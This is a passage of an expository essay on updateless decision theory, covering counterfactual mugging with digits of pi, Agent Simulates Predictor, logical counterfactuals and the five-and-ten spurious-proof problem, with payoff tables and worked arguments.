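I think the example is weaker than the conclusion it supports. The 0.8 is hard to defend, but the argument from the two-row table doesn't depend on it. Whatever the agent believes about its own dancing, a prior over money and dancing can't specify whether the money depends on the policy. So the claim that empirical updatelessness needs only a Bayesian prior and a search for the best policy is true if and only if the prior already relates policies to observations and outcomes.

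### Where the relation could come from

In a textbook puzzle, the author supplies what the prior says about the agent's policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows how to represent this in a diagram. Each variable gets a second node for the rule that governs it, and for the agent's decision that node is its policy. A predictor is modelled by an arrow from the agent's policy to the rule behind the prediction. An updateless agent then considers what would follow from each setting of its policy node, without conditioning on what it sees. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the policy affects the prediction, which determines whether the million is there, so the agent leaves the $1,000 behind. A diagram of the original happy dance problem would have no such arrow. A game tree can supply the same information by listing what follows from each combination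 of moves.

Demski calls this "just cheating" as an answer to his question, because whoever fills in the probabilities for each policy must already know how to condition on one. He thinks the trick kept people from noticing the difficulty for so long. It can also hide a choice between two diagrams that fit the same story. Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code. In one diagram, changing the agent's policy changes only what its own copy of the code compiles into, so the twin is unaffected and the agent should defect. In the other, it changes what the code compiles into everywhere, so the twin changes too and the agent should cooperate.

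*Coherent Care* makes the stipulation explicit by defining a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome. Anyone who has the function can run it on each procedure and see which does best. The agent inside the problem doesn't have the function. Demski counts this as a real drawback of UDT because an updateless agent must supply its own prior, while causal and evidential agents need only their current beliefs.

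Infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world exactly, allows beliefs to depend on the policy. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's originators, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it solves the problems UDT was invented for, including counterfactual mugging. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent computes a separate value for each candidate policy, including randomized ones. It makes the optimal choice, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and two boxes when it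 is below.

But the relation between policy and prediction is again a stipulation. The agent's world model contains the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues note that the agent has nothing to learn. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box also cannot show whether the agent is updateless. In general, the agent updates by a rule that differs from Bayes' law. When an observation rules out a branch, the rule adds the value expected in that branch to a running offset, which keeps later choices consistent with the original plan. When a belief is a single distribution, however, the final rescaling step removes the offset and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

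Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, come closer to deriving the relation. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each a program that generates both the agent's actions and what it observes. The prior is a Solomonoff prior, which gives a program less weight the longer its shortest description is, halving the weight with each extra bit. A universe of the kind they analyse splits into a policy π and an environment ν. They call a prior w decoupled if

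w(π, ν) = w(π) × w(ν)

for every pair, so that knowing the policy tells one nothing about the environment, and coupled otherwise. They prove that a Solomonoff prior is always coupled, whichever universal computer and encoding one uses to measure the length of descriptions.

The proof uses the fact that parts shared by a policy and an environment need to be described only once. Suppose a policy and an environment each take 1,000 bits to describe, but the environment contains another agent built from most of the same parts, so the two together take 1,100 bits. A decoupled prior would give the pair a weight of roughly 2 to the power −2,000, while the Solomonoff prior gives it roughly 2 to the power −1,100. With a suitable choice of pair, the ratio between the two weights can be arbitrarily large.

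These agents revise their beliefs after every action and observation and choose single actions by evidential decision theory, so they are not updateless. Meulemans and colleagues set aside theories that evaluate whole policies, partly because these are hard to formalise in their setting. In a one-off problem with transparent boxes, such an agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so a perfect predictor would leave the second box empty.

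An updateless agent could still use the prior. A policy in this framework covers every possible history, including those that never happen, so "my policy is π" carries the same information as a full set of observation counterfactuals. Conditioning on it gives probabilities for environments without anyone having to draw an arrow between policy and environment. The theorem doesn't establish that these probabilities are the right ones for decisions. Meulemans and colleagues point out that coupling can in principle be arbitrary, and that even a strongly coupled prior can make the same predictions as a decoupled one.

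A policy and an environment can also be correlated without the environment responding to the policy. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is evidence of infection but doesn't cause it, so avoiding kittens doesn't protect against it. A prior that records only how strongly policies and environments are correlated doesn't distinguish the parasite from the predictor, which does respond to the policy.

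Self-knowledge is a further difficulty for an updateless agent. Meulemans and colleagues show that if an agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, including about its own behaviour. They also construct priors that meet this condition. But the convergence happens as the agent updates, and an updateless agent evaluates its policies by its initial beliefs.

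Even updating may not correct a bad prior about the agent's own policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, there are beliefs under which that policy is the agent's best response, because the agent takes any departure from it as evidence of living in a universe with low rewards. The happy dancer likewise keeps dancing because it takes standing still as evidence that no money is coming. One remedy they discuss is to make the agent explore, for example by sometimes acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, so that it tries the alternative and sees what happens. An agent that used such a prior to choose its whole policy would reject the exploring policy too, because exploring is also a departure.

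## Problems in which the uncertain fact is mathematical

Suppose an agent's prior correctly relates its policy to everything Omega might do. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin flip, the prior must also assign probability to more than one value of the digit, which an ordinary Bayesian prior does not. If the agent can calculate the digit, it has to decide whether to act on the result. People who agree about what to do in the coin version have disagreed about this since 2009.

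### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), six months after his coin puzzle. Omega says it has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and found that it is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 on an even digit. An agent that gives each parity a probability of ½ expects to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying, the same as with the coin. A logically omniscient agent already knows the digit is even, so it expects to lose $100 by paying and refuses.

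An agent that has not yet done the calculation can plan for both an even and an odd result, just as it can plan for heads and tails. Nesov was challenging the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not be different.

Omega's task is less like the coin case. To predict what an agent would do on heads, Omega can run the agent's program with "heads" as its input. Suppose instead that the uncertain fact is the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and that the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. The unedited program pays, but Omega needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. In Nesov's account, Omega replaces the calculation with the answer "even" and runs the edited program, which refuses. The edit creates no contradiction, because a program can contain a fixed answer in place of a calculation, though it is then a different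 program.

To make the edit, Omega must find the right place in the program. A coin result arrives through a clearly marked input, but the calculation of a digit might be spread through obscure code with no single line to replace. Nesov thought the meaning of the question would determine which part to edit. One commenter asked what would happen if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and so had to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that such questions have no objective answer, so Omega's answer must be more or less arbitrary. An agent that knew Omega's program and stood to gain enough would rewrite itself to get the answer that pays, whatever decision procedure it started with. Hence no decision procedure could be reflectively consistent across all problems of this sort.

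Nesov replied that the cases differ in degree. Hardly anything else an agent knows depends on the 10,000th digit of pi, so the digit is fairly easy to isolate. Changing whether 1 is even would affect nearly everything else the agent knows.

The same commenter pointed out that the difficulty disappears if Omega predicts what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can then run the program with that message as input. Being told something is an observation, and Dai treated it as one in 2009. He argued that a UDT agent doesn't update on Omega's announcement, so it still treats both parities as possible unless its own calculations rule one out. An agent that cannot do the calculation therefore pays. This version differs from the coin problem only in the prior.

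Choosing the index at random also introduces a chance event that plays the role of the coin toss. Suppose Omega draws a number n between 1 and a million and looks up the nth digit of pi. If that digit is odd, Omega predicts what the agent would do if the draw had produced an index with an even digit, such as 10,000 instead of 10,001. About half of the digits are even, so before the draw the paying policy is worth about $4,950, even to an agent that knows every digit of pi. Such an agent pays if it is updateless about the draw, which is an empirical event.

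In the strict version of logical counterfactual mugging, neither of these changes is available. The rules specify one digit from the start, say the millionth, and nobody chose it for its value. When the agent settles on a policy, it cannot yet calculate the digit, so it gives each parity a probability of ½. The agent can calculate the digit by the time Omega asks for money. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided Omega concludes that the agent would have paid after finding the digit to be even.

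### Acting on the calculation

The last condition matters because Dai at first had a different predictor in mind. In the exchange that led Nesov to write his post, Dai argued that an agent which will be able to calculate the digit should plan to refuse if it is even and pay if it is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100, and the agent calculates the digit and keeps its money. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent being asked. The simulated agent calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so Omega rewards the real agent. Dai saw no reason not to update on the calculation, since doing so gets the agent the better outcome in either case.

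Nesov answered that Omega is not predicting what the agent will do in reality. It is predicting what the agent would do if the digit were even, and an agent with Dai's policy would refuse. The prior values of the three policies show how much depends on this:

| Policy | Omega lets the simulated agent calculate the true digit | Omega replaces the result with "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | $4,950 | $4,950 |
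| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

The dispute is over the order of events inside Omega's prediction. In Dai's version, the simulated agent calculates after Omega poses the question, so it gets the true digit. In Nesov's version, Omega overrides the result after the agent has calculated it.

Dai then suggested, in a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, that Nesov's problem might be about an agent's uncertainty over its own program. When its calculation returns "even", the agent cannot tell whether the digit is even or the agent is the edited copy inside Omega. If it gives each possibility a credence of ½, paying is again worth $4,950, by the same reasoning as for the causal reasoner that might be a simulation. On this account, an agent can believe that a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise and still pay,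 because it doesn't know whether the digit is even. Dai had not worked out the details, and the suggestion fails for any agent that is sure its calculator is sound.

Vladimir Slepnev made the timing explicit in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). His agent must choose its decision algorithm before it knows the digit, and gets the computing power to find the digit only after Omega's offer. If the agent thinks the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, it would want an algorithm that pays even when shown a proof that the digit is even. But the algorithm is then being asked to hand over $100 because of a fact as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

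To show how hard it is to avoid paying, Slepnev modelled commitment as writing a successor. Suppose an AI that cannot calculate the digit must write a program P, which will face Omega with all the computing power it needs and pass its winnings and losses on to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay if asked. Answering "yes" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent that bets on digits of pi according to its probabilities would take that bet. So if an agent should do what it would have committed itself to do, it should pay, however obvious the digit has become.

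One objection is that P has more than one choice to make. A commenter on a related post pointed out that a policy can depend on facts P will calculate later, just as it can on facts P will observe later. The reply was that Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so once P is asked, P learns nothing by calculating it. This reply holds if Omega predicts what P would do after finding the digit to be even. If Omega instead lets a simulated P do the calculation, P can also be asked when the true digit is odd, and Dai's policy uses that case to earn an extra $50.

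The argument also requires that the AI not know whether the digit is even when it writes P. If it already knows that the digit is even, it will write a P that refuses. Slepnev restated the conflict in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), an account of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute meeting. A "stupid" agent, which cannot calculate the digit, should pay, while a "smart" agent, to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1, should refuse. But a stupid agent that has to write a smart one will write one that pays, so a smart agent that refuses is in some sense reflectively inconsistent.

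Slepnev was uncomfortable with the conclusion because it seemed to commit the agent to a permanent "logical prior" over mathematical statements, and to bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. He also distinguished between asking what kind of AI to write and asking what decision theory to follow oneself. He thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to the first question, since whoever writes the program does not yet know the digit. The successor argument has less force for someone who already knows it.

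Other commenters doubted that the problem was well defined. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find it odd, so there may be no answer to the question of what the agent would do if it checked and found the digit even. Slepnev accepted that Omega also has to reason about an impossible situation, which makes stating the problem about as hard as solving it.

Demski uses a card game to show the same conflict without a predictor. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and has every incentive to be accurate. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can avoid any loss by showing it. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will be certain that a hidden card is high. She then loses $1 on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says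 ½ each time and she loses only 25 cents. So she should keep even a low card hidden.

The card could come from a pseudorandom generator whose output neither player can predict when Alice chooses her strategy. Bob only has to know how Alice plays and be unsure which card the generator has produced. He never has to imagine that a piece of mathematics is false.

An agent that pays Omega can still calculate the digit when that helps. Suppose someone offers it a bet in which it wins $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and loses $100 for getting it wrong. Guessing is worth nothing on average, while calculating first guarantees $100, and the agent can see this before it knows the digit. Slepnev therefore wanted a theory on which the agent pays in the mugging but calculates the digit for a straight bet. A policy chosen before the agent knows the digit can do both, since it can use the calculation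 in the bet and disregard it in the mugging.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai's puzzle *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) prompted Slepnev's 2012 post a week later. In the puzzle, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and gives one of the agents control of a universe it has made.

| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
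|---|---|---|
| Who gets control | Paperclip maximizer | Staples maximizer |
| Possible output if making paperclips | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| Possible output if making staples | 10^20 | 10^10 |

The digit is odd, and the paperclip maximizer has checked the calculation. The staples maximizer now asks it to hand over control, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control would give it to the other. That agreement would have given the paperclip maximizer an even chance of 10^20 paperclips, or 5 × 10^19 on average. Without it, the paperclip maximizer had an even chance of 10^10, or 5 × 10^9 on average. The agreement would have been ten billion times better on average, but acting on it now means giving up 10^10 paperclips and getting none in return.

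The case for handing over control depends on what the staples maximizer would have done if the digit had been even, and several commenters thought the deal made sense only if the two agents used the same decision procedure. Unlike the mugging, this problem has no prediction to define, which Dai counted as an advantage. It can be stated without first saying how anyone reasons about an impossible digit, because a solution must itself explain how each agent assesses the other.

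One commenter began by defending the agent that keeps control. The commenter argued that both agents know the digit, so they should use that knowledge to coordinate, and that it rules out the world in which the paperclip maximizer would get anything in return. Dai asked what would happen if Omega described the arrangement before the agent could calculate the digit, and offered to replace the agent with one that would hand over control. Accepting would give the even chance of 10^20, and Dai asked what decision theory would refuse. The commenter changed sides more than once, then admitted not knowing how to think about such decisions. Dai said he was in a similar state.

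Before the calculation, each agent can expect 5 × 10^19 units of what it wants. Once both know the digit, if neither feels bound by the earlier agreement, one gets 10^10 units and the other gets nothing. Both would have done better to ignore the digit, whatever it was, if each could rely on the other to ignore it too.

Dai also gave a more realistic version, in which two people negotiate over the goals of an AI they are building together. They could agree now on a weighted average of their goals, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know how capable the AI is and how efficiently it can pursue each goal. Or they could let the AI set the weights later, with better information. But if the staples maximizer is right, perhaps the two should bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

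It is unclear how much mathematical knowledge the agent should set aside. If the paperclip maximizer should honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit of pi, Dai asked, should it also honour one it would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2?

### Whose ignorance counts

A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* discussed a case in which Omega says it would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if the agent would hand over $1 otherwise. The second prime is 3. An agent whose prior gave 4 a probability above 1/101 would expect to gain from a policy of paying, but it is hard to see why anyone should adopt such a prior.

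The commenter thought the agent should ask how Omega came to pick that statement and use its real ignorance about Omega, rather than pretend to be ignorant of prime numbers. Demski objected to replacing the agent's own prior with the state of ignorance Omega used. An agent that chooses its policy by its own prior has no reason to rewrite itself, but one that borrows Omega's beliefs might. It could pay $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it had always thought extremely unlikely, just because Omega thought that world likely.

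Demski then noticed that Omega might simulate a version of the agent whose prior has been altered so that it believes the strange world is the likely one, and that the real agent would want that version to pay. He was inclined to call this unfair. An agent will rewrite itself if Omega threatens it with disaster for not doing so, and that is not evidence against its decision procedure. In his view, an agent is reflectively inconsistent if it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation, which doesn't include someone else replacing its prior. The commenter eventually agreed that one probably shouldn't pay for the second prime, at least unless Omega does some dramatic editing.

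But the agent's ignorance of whether the statement is true does not by itself determine whether it should pay. Suppose Omega searches for complicated false statements and, for each one, asks the agent for $100, saying that it would have paid the agent $10,000 if the statement were true. The agent gives each statement a probability of ½, so each offer on its own looks like the original mugging. An agent that pays a hundred times loses $10,000 and never had a chance of winning anything. The commenter who proposed this predictor concluded that the agent should refuse, despite its uncertainty about the statements.

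Demski imagined an Omega that arrives at a contradiction, "P and not P", through a process that was equally likely to select a true sentence. The agent knows the contradiction is false, but it might still pay as part of a policy that does well on average over the sentences Omega could have chosen. So depending on how Omega chooses, an agent can have reason to pay over a sentence it knows is false and to refuse over one it is unsure about.

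Several commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought it mattered whether Omega's choice of bet depended on the digit in question. One suggested that Omega should toss a coin to decide whether to look for an odd or an even digit, which would remove any link between the digit and Omega's motives. Another offered to reward the agent if the 10^10th digit was 0, 2 or 5, numbers he said he got from counting fingers and from the letters of the word "reward". The reply was that if the agent could verify this, it should assign the reward a probability of 0.3. Nobody could then pump money out of the agent this way, because the choice of 0, 2 and 5 didn't depend on the actual digit.

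These repairs work mostly by putting an empirical coin, or something like one, back into the problem. Slepnev asked about a world where Omega's program has always referred to the millionth digit. That world has no draw or toss for the agent to be updateless about, so the agent has to rely entirely on its prior over mathematics.

That prior has to include uncertainty about the right facts. Demski wanted the agent to be unsure enough about the digit to pay, but not so unsure that it lost track of the problem and acted randomly. He asked how many facts about prime numbers the agent should use if the mugging depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. The answer can affect whether paying is worthwhile. Suppose the number has about 100 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it is composite and pays $10,000 if it is prime. The policy of paying is worthwhile if the probability that the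 number is prime is above 1/101.

About one number in 230 of that size is prime, so an agent that considers only the size expects to lose $56 by paying, and refuses. If it also considers that the number is odd, the chance of a prime doubles to one in 115, but paying still loses $12 on average, so it refuses again. If it also checks that the number isn't divisible by 3, the chance rises to about one in 77, paying gains $32 on average, and it pays. A complete test would bring the probability to 0 or 1. Demski saw no obvious place to stop, and the same problem arises when a logical inductor chooses a policy after a limited amount of thought.

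### Agent Simulates Predictor

The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which ignoring one's own calculations is much easier to defend than in the mugging, which might seem too strange to justify it. The boxes and payoffs are the usual ones, with one box opaque. The predictor relies on general knowledge of how the agent makes decisions and of the agent's computing power, rather than on a detailed simulation. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor completely.

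Suppose the agent runs the simulation before it chooses and learns for certain whether the opaque box is full. It then assigns probability 1 to the prediction it found, whichever action or policy it considers. Taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because it knows that the agent will work out the prediction and treat it as settled. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly learns from its simulation that the box is empty, and it leaves with $1,000.

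An agent that could not run the simulation, or that ignored its result, would have left with $1 million because the predictor could rely on it to take one box. Using the extra computing power therefore costs the agent $999,000.

The problem closely resembles Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, except that the agent learns what is in the box by calculating instead of looking. UDT handles the transparent boxes by not conditioning on what the agent sees. Here the agent sees nothing, so if it is updateless only about observations, it will treat the simulated prediction as a known fact before it compares policies, and it will take both boxes. To get the million, it has to choose the policy "take one box, whatever the simulation shows" without using the simulation's result, though it can run the simulation afterwards.

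### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

Demski used Agent Simulates Predictor in *Two Types of Updatelessness* to separate two reasons for being updateless. In what he calls all-upside cases, the agent that makes the decision is the one that gains. For example, an agent that takes one box against Drescher's predictor leaves with a million dollars. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays Omega loses $100, and the gain goes to other possible selves it no longer believes in.

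Mixed-upside cases also depend much more on the prior. In logical counterfactual mugging with the usual stakes, the paying policy is better only if the prior probability of an even digit is below 100/101. An agent with a higher prior should refuse, and it is hard to say which prior over a mathematical fact is right. By contrast, against Drescher's predictor, the one-box policy earns $1 million and the two-box policy earns $1,000, whatever probability the agent first gave to a full box.

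Demski suspected that an agent might need a different mechanism for each kind of case. At least one earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handled all-upside cases but not mixed ones, and he thought it unlikely that any natural theory would handle only the mixed ones. He guessed that, for mathematical facts, all-upside updatelessness is what one actually wants and the mixed-upside kind does not work. He later wrote that he still used the distinction but that it had not yet led to a solution for either part.

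One commenter objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. If the agent's simulation shows that the opaque box is full, taking both boxes would bring that same agent $1,001,000, so leaving the $1,000 behind is a sacrifice from its own point of view. The commenter saw a different distinction between the cases. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that Omega asks for money exists whether or not it pays, but an agent facing Drescher's predictor can "destroy the world" it is in by acting differently, because the predictor would not have filled the box for such an agent.

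Demski agreed, and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. A policy rules out some possible worlds and leaves others. Committing to one box replaces a world with $1,000 in it with a world with $1 million, a gain with no gamble. Committing to pay Omega replaces a certain $0 with a loss of $100 on one parity and a gain of $10,000 on the other. This seems a better way to draw the distinction than asking who benefits, because the commenter's objection doesn't apply to it and it still explains why the prior matters so much more in the mugging.

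It also means that some all-upside cases involve impossible digits. In a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega asks for $100 whether the digit is even or odd, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the parity been different. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, and one that never pays gains nothing. Paying is therefore better whatever the prior, but Omega still has to work out what the agent would have done given the impossible digit.

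Empirical updatelessness is enough for a problem if an agent can do as well as possible by choosing as though it had made no observations but still using everything it can calculate. The answers below assume that the agent's prior correctly relates its policy to the predictor.

| Problem | Best policy before the fact is known | Is empirical updatelessness enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging with a coin | Pay | Yes |
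| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Leave the $1,000 | Yes |
| Mugging with a digit at a randomly drawn index | Pay | Yes |
| Mugging with a fixed digit the agent can only be told | Pay | Yes, if the prior leaves the digit open |
| Mugging with a fixed digit, where a simulated agent calculates the true digit | Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | Yes |
| Mugging with a fixed digit, where the predictor replaces the calculated result | Pay | No |
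| Straight bet on a digit | Calculate, then bet | Yes |
| Paperclips and staples | Hand over control, if the other agent would too | No |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | Take one box | No |

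## Logical counterfactuals and which kind of updatelessness needs them

One explanation for why a digit of pi causes more trouble than a coin is that the coin could have landed the other way, but the digit could not have been different. On this view, of the two kinds of updatelessness, only the logical kind depends on a theory of logical counterfactuals.

Decision theorists use logical counterfactuals for two jobs. The first is tracing dependence, which means working out what a predictor, a twin or any other computation would do if the agent's own program gave a different output. The second is describing worlds where mathematics is different, such as one in which an even digit of pi is odd. These worlds matter only to an agent that is updateless about mathematical facts. Agents also need to trace dependence in problems about coin flips, and even in problems where they have nothing to be updateless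 about. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists logical updatelessness and how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals as separate open problems.

### Twins and predictors

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* illustrates the dependence problem with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical, deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating, so its expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 2p + 1 if it defects. Both programs therefore defect, and each gets 1 instead of 2. The calculation is wrong because it includes cases in which the same program gives two different outputs.

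Neither program learns anything before it chooses, by observation or by calculation, so updatelessness cannot help. Each program has to work out what its twin would do if "this program" cooperated and if it defected. The program will do only one of these things, and doing the other is mathematically impossible.

Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT described in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), relies on logical counterfactuals. An FDT agent imagines that its decision function gives a different output and that everything depending on that output changes too, including other people's predictions of it. In Newcomb's problem, one of the two cases the agent compares is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

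To avoid this difficulty, they consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used some other decision function, f, in place of its actual one, d. A world in which the agent runs f is possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has analysed d, so swapping in f changes the agent's action but not the prediction. To make the prediction change too, the agent has to suppose that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f, which brings back the original difficulty.

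The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the paper for a journal, asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the supposition has to be mathematical. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. This works if Omega reads the agent's program before filling the box, because a different program would have caused a different prediction. It works less well for a twin on another machine, because the twin might have stayed the same even if the agent had been different. The agent would also have to suppose that the twin is the one-boxing kind, which assumes the link between them that needed explaining.

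The same is true of counterfactual mugging with a coin. Without the puzzle's rules, an agent that knew only its own program and Omega's would have to work out what Omega's program would output if the agent refused, when in fact the agent pays. Given the agent's program, refusing is impossible, even though the coin could land either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that the task is manageable, because an agent only needs to answer questions about how a particular predictor would respond to a different output, rather than have a general theory of impossible worlds. People seem to handle such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

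### Why a false premise proves too much

In classical logic, everything follows from an impossible assumption, so an agent can't learn what an impossible output would lead to by assuming it and deriving the consequences. Schwarz points out that mathematicians do reason from impossible assumptions, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction and reject the assumption. If FDT evaluated impossible outputs by classical deduction, an agent that in fact takes one box could prove that, if it took both, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would hold a million dollars.

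*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how this can mislead an algorithm. Its proof-based version of UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a policy that provably leads there under the standard axioms of arithmetic, and it returns the first one it finds. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the algorithm to evaluate a program whose only instruction is "choose Low". The axioms prove that this program does not choose Medium, so they also prove that if it does, the outcome is 3. The algorithm may therefore report that Medium is the best policy.

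Probabilities raise a similar problem. An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, because otherwise it could not work anything out. But those axioms imply that the supposition is false. As Schwarz notes, the agent's revised beliefs then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so they are no longer probabilities in the usual sense.

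It is also unclear which piece of mathematics to give up. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal blog, offers five readings of a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If the statement is taken literally, subtracting the same amount from both sides gives 0 ≠ 0. If addition is different only for this pair of numbers, then 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336, and the result of a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. If "1048" is just the name of some other number, arithmetic hasn't changed at all.

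Tracing dependence raises similar questions. Schwarz asks whether FDT's answers in other problems would stay the same if it gave a different answer in one problem. If they could change too, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can go wrong in this way without any predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, it chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and all it cares about is how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has its own source code and the source code of its universe, which pays out whichever amount the agent picks. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form:

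"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets y."

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. This rule can fail even though $5 is less than $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
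2. The first half of P is then true, because the universe pays $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and a conditional with a false premise is true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, because it can reason about both programs.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.
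5. P is therefore provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The reasoning is circular but valid. A proof that taking the $10 would bring nothing leads the agent to take the $5, and taking the $5 makes P true. More thinking doesn't help, because P is true of this agent.

Proof-based UDT avoids this problem. It starts with the best outcome, $10, and looks for an action that provably leads to it, which taking the $10 does. A proof that taking the $5 leads to $10 would make the agent take the $5 and get $5, so a consistent system has no such proof. More generally, this agent can never prove that it will not choose a given policy, because such a proof would imply that the policy leads to the best outcome, and the agent would then choose it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* credits this result to Tsvi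 Benson-Tilsen. However, the method needs an oracle that can determine which statements have proofs, and it works poorly when outcomes are only probable.

Switching to probabilities creates a different problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 has to calculate its expected utility given that it takes the $10, which has probability zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code also knows its own action, so it always has this problem.

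This directly affects the coin version of counterfactual mugging. UDT 1.1 conditions on statements of the form "my policy is π". If the prior includes the agent's own program and has no mathematical uncertainty, every such statement has probability zero except the one naming the policy the agent will choose, so the formula is undefined for all other policies. An ordinary Bayesian prior therefore works for the coin version only if, as an exception, it is uncertain about the agent's own choice.

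A little uncertainty makes the formula defined, but its answers may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably broken, so going right looks terrible to it whatever is at the end of the path. Exploring at unpredictable moments can correct such beliefs, but it can also mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The agent might go unpunished for one random theft, but the interviewer would not hire it if it had a settled willingness to steal.

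### A digit that is hard to prove

Logical counterfactual mugging adds altered mathematics to all this. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* models the problem with nothing but proofs of different lengths. The agent uses short proofs. Omega uses medium proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Any proof of whether the digit is even or odd is long. The payoffs are as follows:

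- If the digit is even and the agent pays, the agent loses $100.
- If the digit is odd and there is a medium proof that "if the digit is even, the agent pays", the agent receives $10,000.
- In every other case, the agent gets nothing.

For each of its two possible answers, the agent looks for short proofs of what it would get if the digit is even and if the digit is odd. It adds the two amounts, which is equivalent to treating the parities as equally likely, and gives the answer with the highest total it can prove.

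If the agent pays, Omega's simulation is a medium proof that it pays, and hence that it pays if the digit is even. The total for paying is −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900, which the agent can prove with a short proof. Refusing would be better than paying only if its total were $10,000, which would require a medium proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if the agent refuses, simulating it is a medium proof that it refuses. Combining these two proofs would give a medium proof that the digit is not even. The model has no medium proofs about the digit, so the agent pays.

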